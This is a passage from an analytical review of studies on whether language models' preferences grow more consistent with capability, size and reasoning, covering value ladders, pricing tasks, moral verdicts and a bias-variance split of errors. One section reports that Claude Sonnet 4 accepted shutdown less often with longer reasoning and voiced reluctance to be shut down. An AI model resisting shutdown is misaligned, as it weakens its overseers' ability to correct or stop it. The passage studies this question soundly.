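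GPT-5.2's lead fits the idea that more capable models are more consistent, but the five models tested come from five different companies. Wasson and colleagues didn't compare models of different sizes, so their results show how consistent each model is but not whether consistency changes with size.

### Can a good reason explain the changes?

A model may have good reasons to rank moral principles differently in different situations. In the most severe block, where a man stops his wife from leaving home, GPT-5.2 ranked the violation of liberty as the worst of the seven violations. In a milder block, where a man tells his girlfriend to convert to his religion, it ranked liberty third. Wasson and colleagues accept that such changes can be reasonable and leave the judgment to experts in ethics.

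This reply can't justify a change that comes from order alone. Swapping the order of the same two situations gives no moral reason for the other one to become worse.

A better defense is that the model treats the two violations as about equally bad and picks between them by position, as Mazeika and colleagues suggest for such cases. The violations within a block are similar in severity, with average ratings at most about one point apart on a five-point scale. But a user who asks only once can't tell that the model is indifferent. In the reversed version of the most severe block, Grok gave its preferred answer at least 90 percent probability in every pair.

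Order also affects people's moral judgments, and Wasson and colleagues consider it unsettled whether models are more sensitive to it than people are. In one direct comparison, *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found strong order effects in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o on a task where order had no significant effect on people.

People also did better than models on the test of moral rankings that Wasson and colleagues adapted. In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, all 28 participants satisfied the weak utility model. The comparison favors people, because researchers have to estimate from repeated choices how often a person picks one option over another, and allow for chance. A model can fail because its exact probability of picking an option is 49 percent instead of 50, while a person with the same tendency would usually pass.

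### What averaging can hide

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the weak utility test and the mixture test. All four ranked physical care first and loyalty last. They call this shared ranking an artifact of averaging, since Gemini passed the mixture test after averaging but not in any single set.

They are right that an average can look orderly when its parts don't, but "artifact" is too strong. Averaging over the two orders is a standard way to remove position bias, and what remains may be a real preference. The researchers also write that the averaged rankings match none of the individual ones, but in their own results, GPT-5.2's average ranking is identical to its ranking in the fourth block, in both orders.

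Averaging over the six blocks is harder to defend because it combines judgments about different acts. Averaging only the two orders within each block would show how many contradictions remain once the effect of position is removed.

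## Does more reasoning make preferences more consistent?

Letting a model reason before it answers usually makes its preferences more consistent, but the gain depends on the model and the measure. On the value ladders, strict monotonicity rose in five of six models and fell in the sixth. In the pricing experiment, all four models contradicted themselves less often, though still about 31 percent of the time. On moral questions, reasoning made little difference to how often a model gave the same verdict after a rewording. The main evidence that longer reasoning reduces consistency comes mostly from questions with right answers, and its measure can get worse while a model's answers become more repeatable.

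### The value ladders with reasoning on

Ajayi and colleagues ran six models on the seven-step ladders with reasoning off and then on. The last two columns give the lowest and highest possible share of curves that are monotone and rise significantly, calculated from the other percentages.

| Model | Monotone, off → on | Significant rise, off → on | Both, reasoning off | Both, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
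| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% → 58.2% | 86.1% → 76.8% | 11.4–25.3% | 35.0–58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% → 74.3% | 82.3% → 70.0% | 36.4–54.1% | 44.3–70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 (standard) | 41.3% → 58.6% | 77.2% → 66.3% | 18.5–41.3% | 24.9–58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% → 80.1% | 63.5% → 58.0% | 39.5–63.5% | 38.1–58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% → 74.0% | 89.6% → 74.3% | 61.5–71.9% | 48.3–74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% → 70.7% | 79.1% → 75.8% | 58.6–79.1% | 46.5–70.7% |

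The gains in monotone curves for the three GPT-5.4 models are probably not due to chance. Even in the worst case, where all 30 curves from a ladder pass or fail together, these gains are 2.5 to 5 standard errors. Under the same assumption, the gains for Opus 4.6 and Nemotron are less than one standard error, and GLM's decline is about 1.4 standard errors. The abstract says that models with time to reason are less incoherent, without listing GLM as an exception.

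It is less clear that the models' preferences became more orderly, because the share of curves with a significant rise fell in all six models. Firmer choices could explain why more curves passed the strict test while fewer rose significantly. If reasoning leads a model to pick the ladder option at all seven steps, instead of varying its choice at the lower ones, its curve becomes flat, which passes the strict test but isn't a rise. Only Nano certainly had a larger share of curves that met both criteria, since its lowest possible share with reasoning on is above its highest possible share with reasoning off.

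Ajayi and colleagues changed the prompt along with the reasoning setting. They told the model to reply with only "A" or "B" when reasoning was off, and to take its time and reason through the question when reasoning was on. The comparison therefore shows the combined effect of both changes.

When both models reason, Mini's lead over the standard model grows from 12.8 to 15.7 points, while Nano almost catches up with the standard model. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that reasoning matters more than size. This is true for Nano, where turning reasoning on adds 32.9 points and moving to Mini without reasoning adds 28.8. But in the three models outside the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning changed the score by less than 9 points in either direction.

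They also argue that reasoning only brings out order that a model already has, because the gains were smallest on the topics where choices were least orderly. For the standard GPT-5.4, the share of monotone curves rose from 56 to 90 percent for life and species, but only from 7 to 10 percent for religion. Comparing models suggests the opposite, because Nano had the least orderly choices and gained the most. The topic comparison is also weak because it rests on only five ladders.

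### Choices and prices

The pricing experiment, which compared models' choices between gambles with the prices they put on them, gives clearer evidence that more reasoning helps. When probabilities were written as decimals, the average inconsistency rate fell from 48.4 percent at the lowest reasoning settings to 30.7 percent at the highest. The minimum disagreement possible under any pairing of the answers fell from 34.2 to 27.1 percent.

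The gap between these two rates measures wavering, because it is zero whenever a model's choice or its price ranking never varies. It shrank from 14.2 to 3.6 points, so steadier answers account for 10.6 points of the 17.7-point total improvement, and closer agreement between choices and prices accounts for the other 7.1. Some of the 7.1 may be due to chance, since unsteady answers inflate the minimum when there are only ten of each.

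Reasoning also left the balance between the two kinds of contradiction almost unchanged. The human pattern, in which a model chooses the safe bet but puts a higher price on the long shot, made up about four fifths of the inconsistency at both settings. It fell from 38.9 to 25.4 points, while the opposite pattern fell from 9.5 to 5.3.

Claude Opus 4.7 improved most and GPT-5.5 least. The high settings also produced much longer visible answers, averaging 452.4 tokens compared with 47.3, so the models may have benefited from working through the problem in the answer. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 3 Flash contradicted itself less even though its visible answers became slightly shorter, from 52.1 to 47.9 tokens.

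In Yamin and colleagues' study of medical decisions, with more reasoning, GPT-5's stated costs matched its decisions better, but the costs fitted to those decisions predicted fewer of them.

### Moral verdicts

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models each of 100 moral scenarios three times with reasoning off and three times with it on. Gemini 3 Flash has no setting that fully switches reasoning off, so Madur compared its minimal and low settings.

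Ten of the dilemmas came in two wordings, which gave 50 pairs of verdicts across the five models. The verdicts matched in 48 pairs without reasoning and in 46 with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.1 each had one fewer matching pair with reasoning. This is a null result, but the models had almost no room to improve, and ten pairs per model are too few to detect a modest change.

Reasoning may help more when the people in a scenario change. Another ten dilemmas each came in three versions that differed in details such as the people's nationality, religion or age. With reasoning, the number of dilemmas in which the verdict varied between versions fell from three to one for DeepSeek and from two to one for GPT-5.5. No model became less consistent, but these counts are also very small.

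When Madur turned reasoning on, Claude changed its verdict in 1 percent of scenarios and Qwen3.5 in 9 percent. But Claude used an average of only 33 reasoning tokens per answer, compared with 2,639 for Qwen3.5, so Claude's stability is weak evidence about the effect of long reasoning. All five models changed the ethical theory they named more often than they changed their verdict, so reasoning may affect a model's justification more than its choice.

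Madur also found that reasoning raised the average number of agreeing pairs of models from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten on 21 disputed scenarios. But Madur selected these scenarios because the models disagreed on them without reasoning, so some of the disagreement would probably have disappeared in any second measurement. Across all 100 scenarios, agreement between models hardly changed.

Larger tests show that reasoning models can still be unstable. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) asked models who was at fault in stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They varied whether the models gave their verdict before or after their explanation, and whether the instructions came with the story or in a separate system message.

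Four reasoning models changed 19.4 percent of their verdicts, and four ordinary models changed between 22 and 28 percent. The ordinary models' figures cover only unedited stories, while the reasoning models' figure also includes edited ones, so the small difference can't show that reasoning made the models more consistent. Some of the changes are also run-to-run variation, since the ordinary models changed 4 to 13 percent of their verdicts when asked the same question again.

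van Nuenen and Sachdeva then looked for signs that a model had checked or reconsidered its conclusion. When the models did this under all three sets of instructions, their verdicts agreed across the instructions in 37.9 percent of cases. When they never did it, the figure was 76.2 percent. This doesn't mean that checking made the verdicts unstable. If one model checked its verdict on a story, the others did so 85.2 percent of the time, so difficult stories probably caused both the checking and the instability.

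### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, report that models become more incoherent the longer they reason. They want to know whether a failing AI system consistently pursues the wrong goal or behaves unpredictably. For this they split a model's error into bias, a steady tendency toward a wrong answer, and variance, the variation between answers to the same question:

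error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. Suppose a question has two options and a model answers correctly with probability p. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average squared error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Three imaginary models show how this works:

| Model | Right answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
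|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wrong | 0 of 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Guesses | 5 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Usually right | 8 of 10 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |

The model that is usually right gives the same answer more often than the one that guesses, but its error-incoherence is higher, because on a single question like this error-incoherence equals accuracy. Error-incoherence is a sensible measure of how a model fails, but it doesn't measure preference consistency. For most multiple-choice results, Hägele and colleagues use a version based on probabilities, and they find similar trends with squared errors.

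### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, collecting at least 30 answers per question. On science questions and programming tasks, error-incoherence was higher where models reasoned longer or took more actions. Since models reason longer on hard questions, the researchers also split the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was similar.

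This is good evidence that long reasoning is associated with unstable answers, even on the same question. It doesn't show that length causes instability, because the reasoning may run longer on attempts where it has already become confused.

Changing the reasoning budget, which limits or guides how much a model reasons, is a better test of whether reasoning itself affects consistency. On the science questions, larger budgets raised accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, in every model except Sonnet 4. If both the total error and that share fall, the variance must fall too. So in most of these models, a larger budget made the answers more repeatable, even though their longest answers were the least stable.

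The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. In Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, error-incoherence fell with size on easy exam questions. On the hardest ones it stayed level or rose, though the results there were very noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 showed no upward trend on the hardest questions of the general-knowledge exam.

Error-incoherence can rise even when a larger model's answers vary less. If a small model has a squared bias of 0.40 and a variance of 0.20, and a large one has 0.10 for each, error-incoherence rises from 33 to 50 percent although the variance has halved. Hägele and colleagues found that bias fell faster than variance on the hardest questions, which is enough to produce the rise. They found the same in very small models trained to imitate a step-by-step method for minimizing a mathematical function. These results are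 weak evidence that larger models are less consistent, and they don't concern preferences.

### Questions about shutdown and other values

The value-laden part of the study uses the human-written safety questions from Perez and colleagues' evaluations, such as whether the model accepts being shut down. Error here means departing from the answer the dataset labels as safe. A model that always objects to shutdown therefore has a large bias but no variance, and its preference is perfectly consistent.

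Error-incoherence again rose with reasoning length, but the results were noisier. Hägele and colleagues also left out question sets without a noticeable trend, which may make the pattern look more general than it is. In their most striking example, a question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every attempt. They chose this question because its variance was among the highest in the dataset.

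The researchers also removed the answer options and let the models reply freely. They converted each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how far the 30 replies to a question lay from their average. Replies varied more on questions with longer reasoning, with a few exceptions. This measure is closer to preference consistency because it doesn't require a right answer. But embeddings also reflect wording, and questions that invite more thought may allow more kinds of reply. The researchers report no trend with model size for any of the value-laden questions.

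A larger reasoning budget can also change a model's stated preferences. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of questions to measure how often models accepted being turned off. As reasoning increased, Claude Sonnet 4's rate fell from 60 to 47 percent, while o3's rose from 72 to 76 percent and DeepSeek R1's stayed at 71 to 72 percent. Trends on most of the other safety tasks were flat or noisy.

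These percentages show which way the models answered, but not how consistently. A model that accepts shutdown 60 percent of the time might always accept on 60 percent of the questions and always refuse on the rest. It might also answer every question at random with a 60 percent chance of accepting, in which case two attempts at the same question would match only 52 percent of the time.

Sonnet 4's change matters for predicting its answers, because a preference measured with little reasoning may not hold with more. Without reasoning, it tended to deny any wish to continue. With a large reasoning budget, it often expressed reluctance to be shut down, but also asked whether the reluctance was real or simulated. The longer answer may be a more careful description or a role that the model's reasoning led it to adopt, and we can't tell which from the percentages.

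### Why reasoning might help or harm

If reasoning makes preferences more consistent, the best-supported explanation is that it reduces position bias, since Wang and colleagues and Li and colleagues both found less of it in reasoning models. A model that considers both options before picking a letter should be less likely to default to a particular letter. Testing the same model at different reasoning settings, with the options in both orders, would help separate this effect from general capability.

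Reasoning may also let a model notice and correct its mistakes. Hägele and colleagues think this is how larger budgets reduce error-incoherence, but their evidence is indirect. When they averaged several of o4-mini's answers to science questions, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same. This shows that combining separate attempts makes answers steadier, but it doesn't show that one long attempt does the same. They also counted how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait", a possible sign of self-correction. Writing it more often had no clear relation to error-incoherence on the science questions and went with higher error-incoherence on the general-knowledge exam.

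It may be harder for a model to correct its reasoning when a question has no right answer. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), extra computation works best when a reliable mechanism can evaluate or combine the model's attempts, and may otherwise amplify faulty reasoning. A model can check a sum, but it has no comparable way to check whether a carbon tax is better than abolishing the death penalty.

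Longer reasoning could make preferences less consistent because small random differences accumulate. If a model begins with the cost of a carbon tax in one attempt and with its effect on emissions in another, the rest of its reasoning may diverge. Hägele and colleagues propose this mechanism but say they didn't test it. Researchers could test it by giving a model part of its own earlier reasoning and measuring how much the final answers still vary.

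There is more direct evidence that reasoning can make models attend to irrelevant details. Gema and colleagues asked models to count two objects in prompts that also contained unrelated mathematics. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90 percent as it reasoned longer. When it predicted students' grades, more reasoning shifted its attention from study hours, the best predictor, to sleep and stress. Giving it examples with known grades largely corrected this.

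If the same happened in value-laden choices, a model's preference would depend more on incidental wording. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's tests of reasoning models offer a hint of this. QwQ-32B, which often reconsidered its verdicts, changed 26.9 percent of them after trivial edits to the stories, compared with 12.9 to 21.2 percent for the other three models. But this is one model, and it differs from the others in more than how it reasons.

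Longer reasoning and larger size also seem to cause different failures. Gema and colleagues tested models on tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, on which larger models had done worse, and found that longer reasoning caused hardly any decline. So if larger models do worse on a task, models that reason for longer won't necessarily do worse on it too.

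## Can a general rise and these exceptions both be true?

Both can be true, and the evidence fits this fairly well. The studies that find a rise mostly compare many models on a fixed list of options. Most exceptions appear when researchers compare a base model with its assistant, or change an option, the user or the answer format. Occasional reversals within a family would also be unsurprising if size helps but isn't the only influence. However, the studies that find a rise share several weaknesses with those that don't.

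### The studies side by side

In the table, "rises" means that the larger, more capable, more heavily trained or longer-reasoning models were more consistent.

| Study | Task | Format | Models | What varied | Consistency | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Fixed outcomes | Forced choice | 23, many families | Capability | Rises | Trend |
| Wang and colleagues | Questions, work tasks | Forced choice, then the task | 20, ten companies | Capability | Rises on questions, less clear on work tasks | Trend |
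| Reusens and colleagues | Hotel rooms | Forced choice | Smaller and larger models | Size | Mostly rises | Trend |
| Hong and colleagues | Holding a position | Conversation | Qwen2.5, Llama 3 | Size | Rises | Trend |
| Ajayi and colleagues | Improved outcomes | Forced choice | GPT-5.4 | Size | Rises, then falls | Trend |
| Wei and colleagues | Opinions, with the user described | Multiple choice | PaLM | Size | Falls | Trend |
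| Song and colleagues | Gambles | Choice probabilities | 20 open models | Size | No consistent relation | Trend |
| Chawla and colleagues | Dilemmas, jokes, facts | Forced choice | Seven, with two pairs from one family | Size and generation | Mixed | Mostly level |
| Moore and colleagues | Controversial topics | Letter probabilities | Llama 2, Llama 3, Yi | Post-training | Falls | Trend |
| Cheung and colleagues | Moral advice | Yes or no | Llama 3.1 | Post-training | Falls | Trend |
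| Itzhak and colleagues | Decoys, sure gains | Choice | T5, Mistral | Post-training | Falls | Trend |
| Yang and colleagues | Opinions, with the user described | Multiple choice | SmolLM3, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 | Post-training | Falls | Trend |
| Nair and Wang | Everyday dilemmas | Choices and written arguments | Five families | Post-training | Mixed | Trend |
| Ajayi and colleagues | Improved outcomes | Forced choice | Six models | Reasoning | Rises in five | Trend |
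| The pricing experiment | Gambles | Choices and prices | Four companies | Reasoning | Rises | Trend |
| Madur | Reworded dilemmas | Verdict | Five models | Reasoning | No detectable change | Null result |
| Hägele and colleagues | Safety questions | Multiple choice, free answers | Several families | Reasoning length | Falls, with much noise | Trend |
| Ford and colleagues | Travel, housing | Two price questions | Six models | Nothing | Not compared | Level |
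| Wasson and colleagues | Moral principles | Answer probabilities | Five models | Nothing | Not compared | Level |
| Lee | Rewritten dilemmas | Choice | Eight models | Nothing | Not compared | Level |

The exceptions are most common in comparisons of base models with assistants, where four of five studies found that assistants were less consistent. These results don't contradict a rise in consistency among assistants, the only models that Mazeika et al. and Wang et al. compared. Several of the studies may also have found a fall only because base models that answer almost at random look unbiased.

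The effect of size depends on the task. Larger models are usually more consistent when the options stay the same or when the models have to defend a position. The clearest exceptions are PaLM, which followed the user's views more as it got larger, and GPT-5.4, whose largest model kept improved options in order less often than the mid-sized one.

No study in the table tests agreement between answer formats or rankings of moral principles across a range of model sizes, so it is unclear whether either changes with size. GPT-5.4 is the only proprietary family from 2026 with a size comparison, and the finding of inverse scaling in sycophancy comes from models from 2022 and 2023.

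### Do the studies measure the same thing?

Whether a study finds a model's preferences consistent can depend on which options it offers. Suppose a model ranks a carbon tax above abolishing the death penalty, and abolition above free community college. These choices contain no cycle. Now add a better carbon tax, which cuts emissions further. The model prefers the better tax to the ordinary one, but prefers abolition to the better tax. Because it also prefers the ordinary tax to abolition, its preferences now form a cycle. A study that never offered the better tax would find the model's preferences perfectly consistent.

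Ajayi and colleagues make this objection to earlier work. They cite philosophers who argue that finding a scale that fits a fixed set of choices proves little, and they want to know whether the preferences extend to new cases. But a good fit is better evidence than this suggests. Random choices rarely form a ranking, and the scales fitted by Mazeika and colleagues also predict choices left out of the fitting. On the ladders, the closest curve that never changes direction explains an average of 93 percent of the variation in win rates. A scale that included the improved options might still predict most choices, even though many curves fail the strict test.

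The choice of measure can even change the shape of the trend within one family and one experiment. These are the results for GPT-5.4 with reasoning off:

| Measure | Nano | Mini | Standard | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparisons in the intended order | 95.8% | 98.4% | 99.0% | Rise |
| Ladders with every direct comparison in order | 24% | 56% | 70% | Rise |
| Strictly monotone curves | 25.3% | 54.1% | 41.3% | Rise, then fall |
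| Curves with a significant rise | 86.1% | 82.3% | 77.2% | Fall |

A defender of the general claim can point to the first two rows, where the largest model is the best at recognizing an improvement. A critic can answer that this makes its third-row score more of a problem, because the model can identify the better version but doesn't reliably apply that ranking against other options. The fourth row is harder to interpret, since firm choices can produce flat curves without any contradiction.

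The study by Mazeika and colleagues also contains a trend toward a pattern that can produce inconsistency. They had models choose between $1,000 now and a delayed payment of between half and 30 times as much, with delays of 1 to 60 months. In more capable models, the value of delayed money followed a hyperbolic curve more closely and an exponential curve less closely. Exponential discounting takes the same percentage off the value for every month of delay. Hyperbolic discounting takes off a lot at first and less later, for example

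value today = amount / (1 + 0.2 × months of delay)

By this formula, $1,150 in one month is worth $958 today, so the model takes $1,000 now. If both payments are a year further away, the $1,000 is worth $294 today and the $1,150 is worth $319, so the model prefers the $1,150. Once the year has passed, it will switch to the $1,000, although neither payment has changed.

The reversal is a prediction from the curve, because the researchers always offered the $1,000 immediately. They also excluded models whose answers gave no consistent curve from their main analysis. People discount hyperbolically too. Still, the result shows that choices can become more orderly while following a pattern that implies a contradiction.

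Some changes of format are less damaging. *PriceBench* (2026), which measures the preferences of language models that book for customers, varied the prompt for six models, with changes such as moving the price to the top of each description and asking for written reasoning before the answer. These changes affected how firmly the models chose and the dollar values inferred from their choices, but not which options they favored. This supports the view that a preference can survive a new format and change only in strength. But every version still ended in a choice, so the test doesn't cover the conflict between choosing and pricing.

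Researchers also disagree about what to measure. Averaging over many answers is a sensible way to find a model's general tendencies. Chawla and colleagues object that a user receives only one answer, which may differ from the average. Both approaches are legitimate, but averages can become more consistent without single answers improving as much.

### Can a trend hold across families and fail within them?

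It can, because the trend may come mostly from differences between families. In this invented example, each cell gives a model's capability score and then its consistency score:

| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 10, 50 | 20, 60 | 30, 52 |
| Middle | 30, 62 | 40, 72 | 50, 64 |
| Newest | 50, 74 | 60, 84 | 70, 76 |

Across all nine models, capability and consistency correlate at 0.85. Yet in every family, the large model is 8 points less consistent than the medium one. If we subtract each family's average from its members' scores, the correlation drops to 0.19. A company would usually get a more consistent model by switching from an old family to a new one, but a less consistent one by moving from medium to large within a family.

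The position-bias estimates published by Wang and colleagues contain a milder real example. On the Quora questions, bias tends to fall with capability across the 20 models, with a correlation of about −0.44. Anthropic's four models don't follow this pattern:

| Model | Capability score | How often it would pick its favored position between equally attractive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19 | 66% |
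| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44 | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53 | 72% |

Opus 4.6 is the only one of the four models that ran with reasoning. On the work tasks, Sonnet 4.5 was by far the most biased and Opus 4.6 the least, so whether the exception appears depends on the task as well as the model family.

Linguists have a similar problem because related languages inherit shared features. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes a hierarchical model that gives each language one component shared with its family and another of its own. The paper uses it to test whether the position of affixes, such as prefixes and suffixes, is related to the position of words like "in" and "on". The hierarchical model fits the data far better than one that treats all languages as independent. It shows a correlation across families, but testing whether the features are also correlated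 within families requires a model with a separate correlation at each level.

The same method would suit language models. Neither Mazeika and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues separate the two levels for consistency in their main results. Wang and colleagues repeated one analysis with each family left out in turn, but it concerned models' aversion to tedious tasks. The same check on preference cycles would show whether a single family accounts for the trend, though not whether the trend holds within families.

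A second closely related model also adds less evidence than an unrelated one would, because closely related models tend to perform alike. *PhyloLM* (2024) adapts genetic distance to language models and uses it to predict their benchmark scores. For models from families left out of the fitting, the distances accounted for about 48 percent of the variation in scores.

If the 23 models tested by Mazeika and colleagues provide only as much evidence as ten independent ones, the 95 percent range for their correlation of 0.76 between capability and held-out accuracy runs from 0.25 to 0.94. This is a much weaker result, but it still favors a rise. Defenders of the general claim therefore have a good answer to critics who cite one family, since a single reversal doesn't rule out a trend across many. The critics' best answer is that a trend between families may reflect newer training methods, so it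 doesn't show that making a particular model larger will make its preferences more consistent.

### What happens when scores approach their limit?

Large differences in reliability look small when a measure is near its maximum or minimum. GPT-5.4 Mini put 98.4 percent of direct comparisons in the intended order and the standard model 99.0 percent. Their error rates were therefore 1.6 and 1.0 percent, which means Mini made about 60 percent more mistakes. The difference is easier to see in the share of ladders with no mistakes, which was 56 percent for Mini and 70 percent for the standard model.

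Cycle rates have the same problem near zero. In the Quora experiment, Wang and colleagues divided the questions into 20 groups of ten and compared questions only within a group, which gives 2,400 triads per model. A cycle rate of 1 percent is therefore 24 cycles, and 0.5 percent is 12. That difference would be barely enough to distinguish the two rates even if the triads were independent, and they aren't, because they overlap. The researchers use the logarithm of the cycle rate, so a fall from 2 to 1 percent counts as much as a fall from 20 to 10 percent. This makes differences between good models visible but also magnifies chance differences.

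Scores on capability measures can reach a limit too, as MMLU scores have for many newer models. If models that differ greatly in ability score nearly the same, a real relation between ability and consistency will be harder to detect.

A ceiling may explain why the seven models Zhou and Ackerman tested had such similar prediction rates. But it can't explain the drop in monotone curves from GPT-5.4 Mini to the standard model, because both scores are far from either limit. A ceiling can also hide either a rise or a reversal. If two models both score 99 percent on an easy test, either one may do better on a harder test.

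### What does a product name reveal about size?

A model's name usually indicates whether it is meant to be larger than another model, but not how else the two differ. Ajayi and colleagues list the GPT-5.4 models as Nano, Mini and standard, without parameter counts. Models with such names may also differ in their training data, amount of training for their size and post-training, and one may have been distilled from another. Any of these differences could make the larger model's preferences less consistent, even if size itself made preferences more consistent.

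This is a strong reply to the claim that the GPT-5.4 results show an effect of size, but critics can apply the same reasoning to the general rise. When Wang and colleagues replaced their capability index with release date, the correlation with cycle rates on the Quora questions went from −0.67 to −0.69, and the correlation with preference strength went from 0.51 to 0.62. Newer models tend to be more consistent, but it isn't possible to tell from these data whether capability or something else about recent training is responsible.

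Reasoning is correlated with capability in the same data. None of the six lowest-scoring models reasoned before answering, while the six highest-scoring models all either reasoned every time or could choose to.

*PriceBench* treats parameter counts and price tiers as only partial measures of capability, so it repeats its capability analysis with a public index that covers open and proprietary models. An index makes models from different companies easier to compare, but it can't separate the effects of size, data and training. To separate them, researchers would need to train models of several sizes on the same data, apply the same post-training and test them at the same reasoning setting. Training several versions at each size would also show how much consistency varies by chance.

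The general claim is therefore safer as a prediction than as an explanation. If we know only that one model is more capable than another, we should expect it to be more consistent on a fixed list of choices, but we can't conclude that its size is the reason.

### How much can three models prove?

A comparison of only a few models is weak evidence about a general trend. Three models can be ordered by consistency in six ways. If size made no difference, each order would be equally likely, so consistency would rise with size across all three models one time in six. The chance would be 1 in 24 with four models and 1 in 120 with five. The largest of three models would also be less consistent than the middle-sized one half the time.

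A real trend would also often produce exceptions. Suppose each family has a small, medium and large model, and each step up in size adds 10 points to consistency on average, but differences in training scatter the models around that trend with a standard deviation of 10 points. The large model would then score below the medium one in 24 percent of families. Consistency would rise at both steps in only 54 percent of families, so a group of five families would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one exception.

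So the reversal in GPT-5.4 is compatible with a substantial general rise, but also with no relation between size and consistency. Critics would have a stronger case if the same reversal appeared in several families. If size had no effect between the medium and large models, the large one would score lower in five out of five families only 1 time in 32.

Asking each model more questions makes the difference between the tested models more certain, but it adds no information about other models. For example, Chawla and colleagues estimate that Gemma 4 31B has 3.12 effective rankings of jokes, with a 95 percent range of only 3.09 to 3.15. That precision doesn't show that the next larger Gemma will have even more.

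Researchers also have to decide what counts as a separate piece of evidence. *PriceBench* used a cluster bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on new samples drawn from the original data and keeps all the answers about one pair of options together. Across 500 such samples from 450 pairs, the models' rank order hardly changed, with average correlations of 0.996 for price sensitivity and 0.991 for willingness to pay. This is good evidence that the order doesn't depend on a few questions. To test a trend across models, researchers would also have to resample the models, preferably by whole families.

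Ajayi and colleagues give no uncertainty range for the differences between GPT-5.4 sizes. Resampling whole ladders would provide one for these three models, but it couldn't show what happens in other families. They acknowledge that six of their configurations use GPT-5.4 and that other families are underrepresented.

### When does a null result count against a rise?

A null result counts against a rise only if its uncertainty range excludes any rise large enough to matter. Failing to find a statistically significant trend isn't enough, because a small study can miss a large one. The table shows the 95 percent range when researchers observe a correlation of exactly zero between size and consistency, assuming that the models are independent:

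| Number of models | Correlations compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.88 to 0.88 |
| 10 | −0.63 to 0.63 |
| 20 | −0.44 to 0.44 |
| 44 | −0.30 to 0.30 |

Ten independent models could therefore be enough to rule out a correlation as strong as the 0.76 that Mazeika and colleagues found for held-out accuracy. It would take about 16 to rule out the 0.51 that Wang and colleagues found for preference strength on Quora, and about 44 to rule out a modest correlation of 0.30. If the models were related, each test would need more of them.

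The work-task result in the study by Wang and colleagues doesn't meet this standard. They report a correlation of −0.25 after excluding the strongly position-biased models, with a p-value of 0.42 but no range. The range is about −0.70 to 0.35, which includes the −0.60 they found on the Quora questions after the same kind of exclusion. The result therefore can't show that the trend is absent, or even weaker, on work tasks.

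Madur's result on reasoning is also inconclusive. If we treat the 50 pairs of verdicts as independent, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 13 percentage points in the share of matching verdicts to a rise of about 5.

Zhou and Ackerman's null result on effort is much more informative, because its range rules out a large effect and their test could have detected one. But they didn't compare models by size. None of the table's null results on consistency has a reported range narrow enough to rule out a moderate rise.
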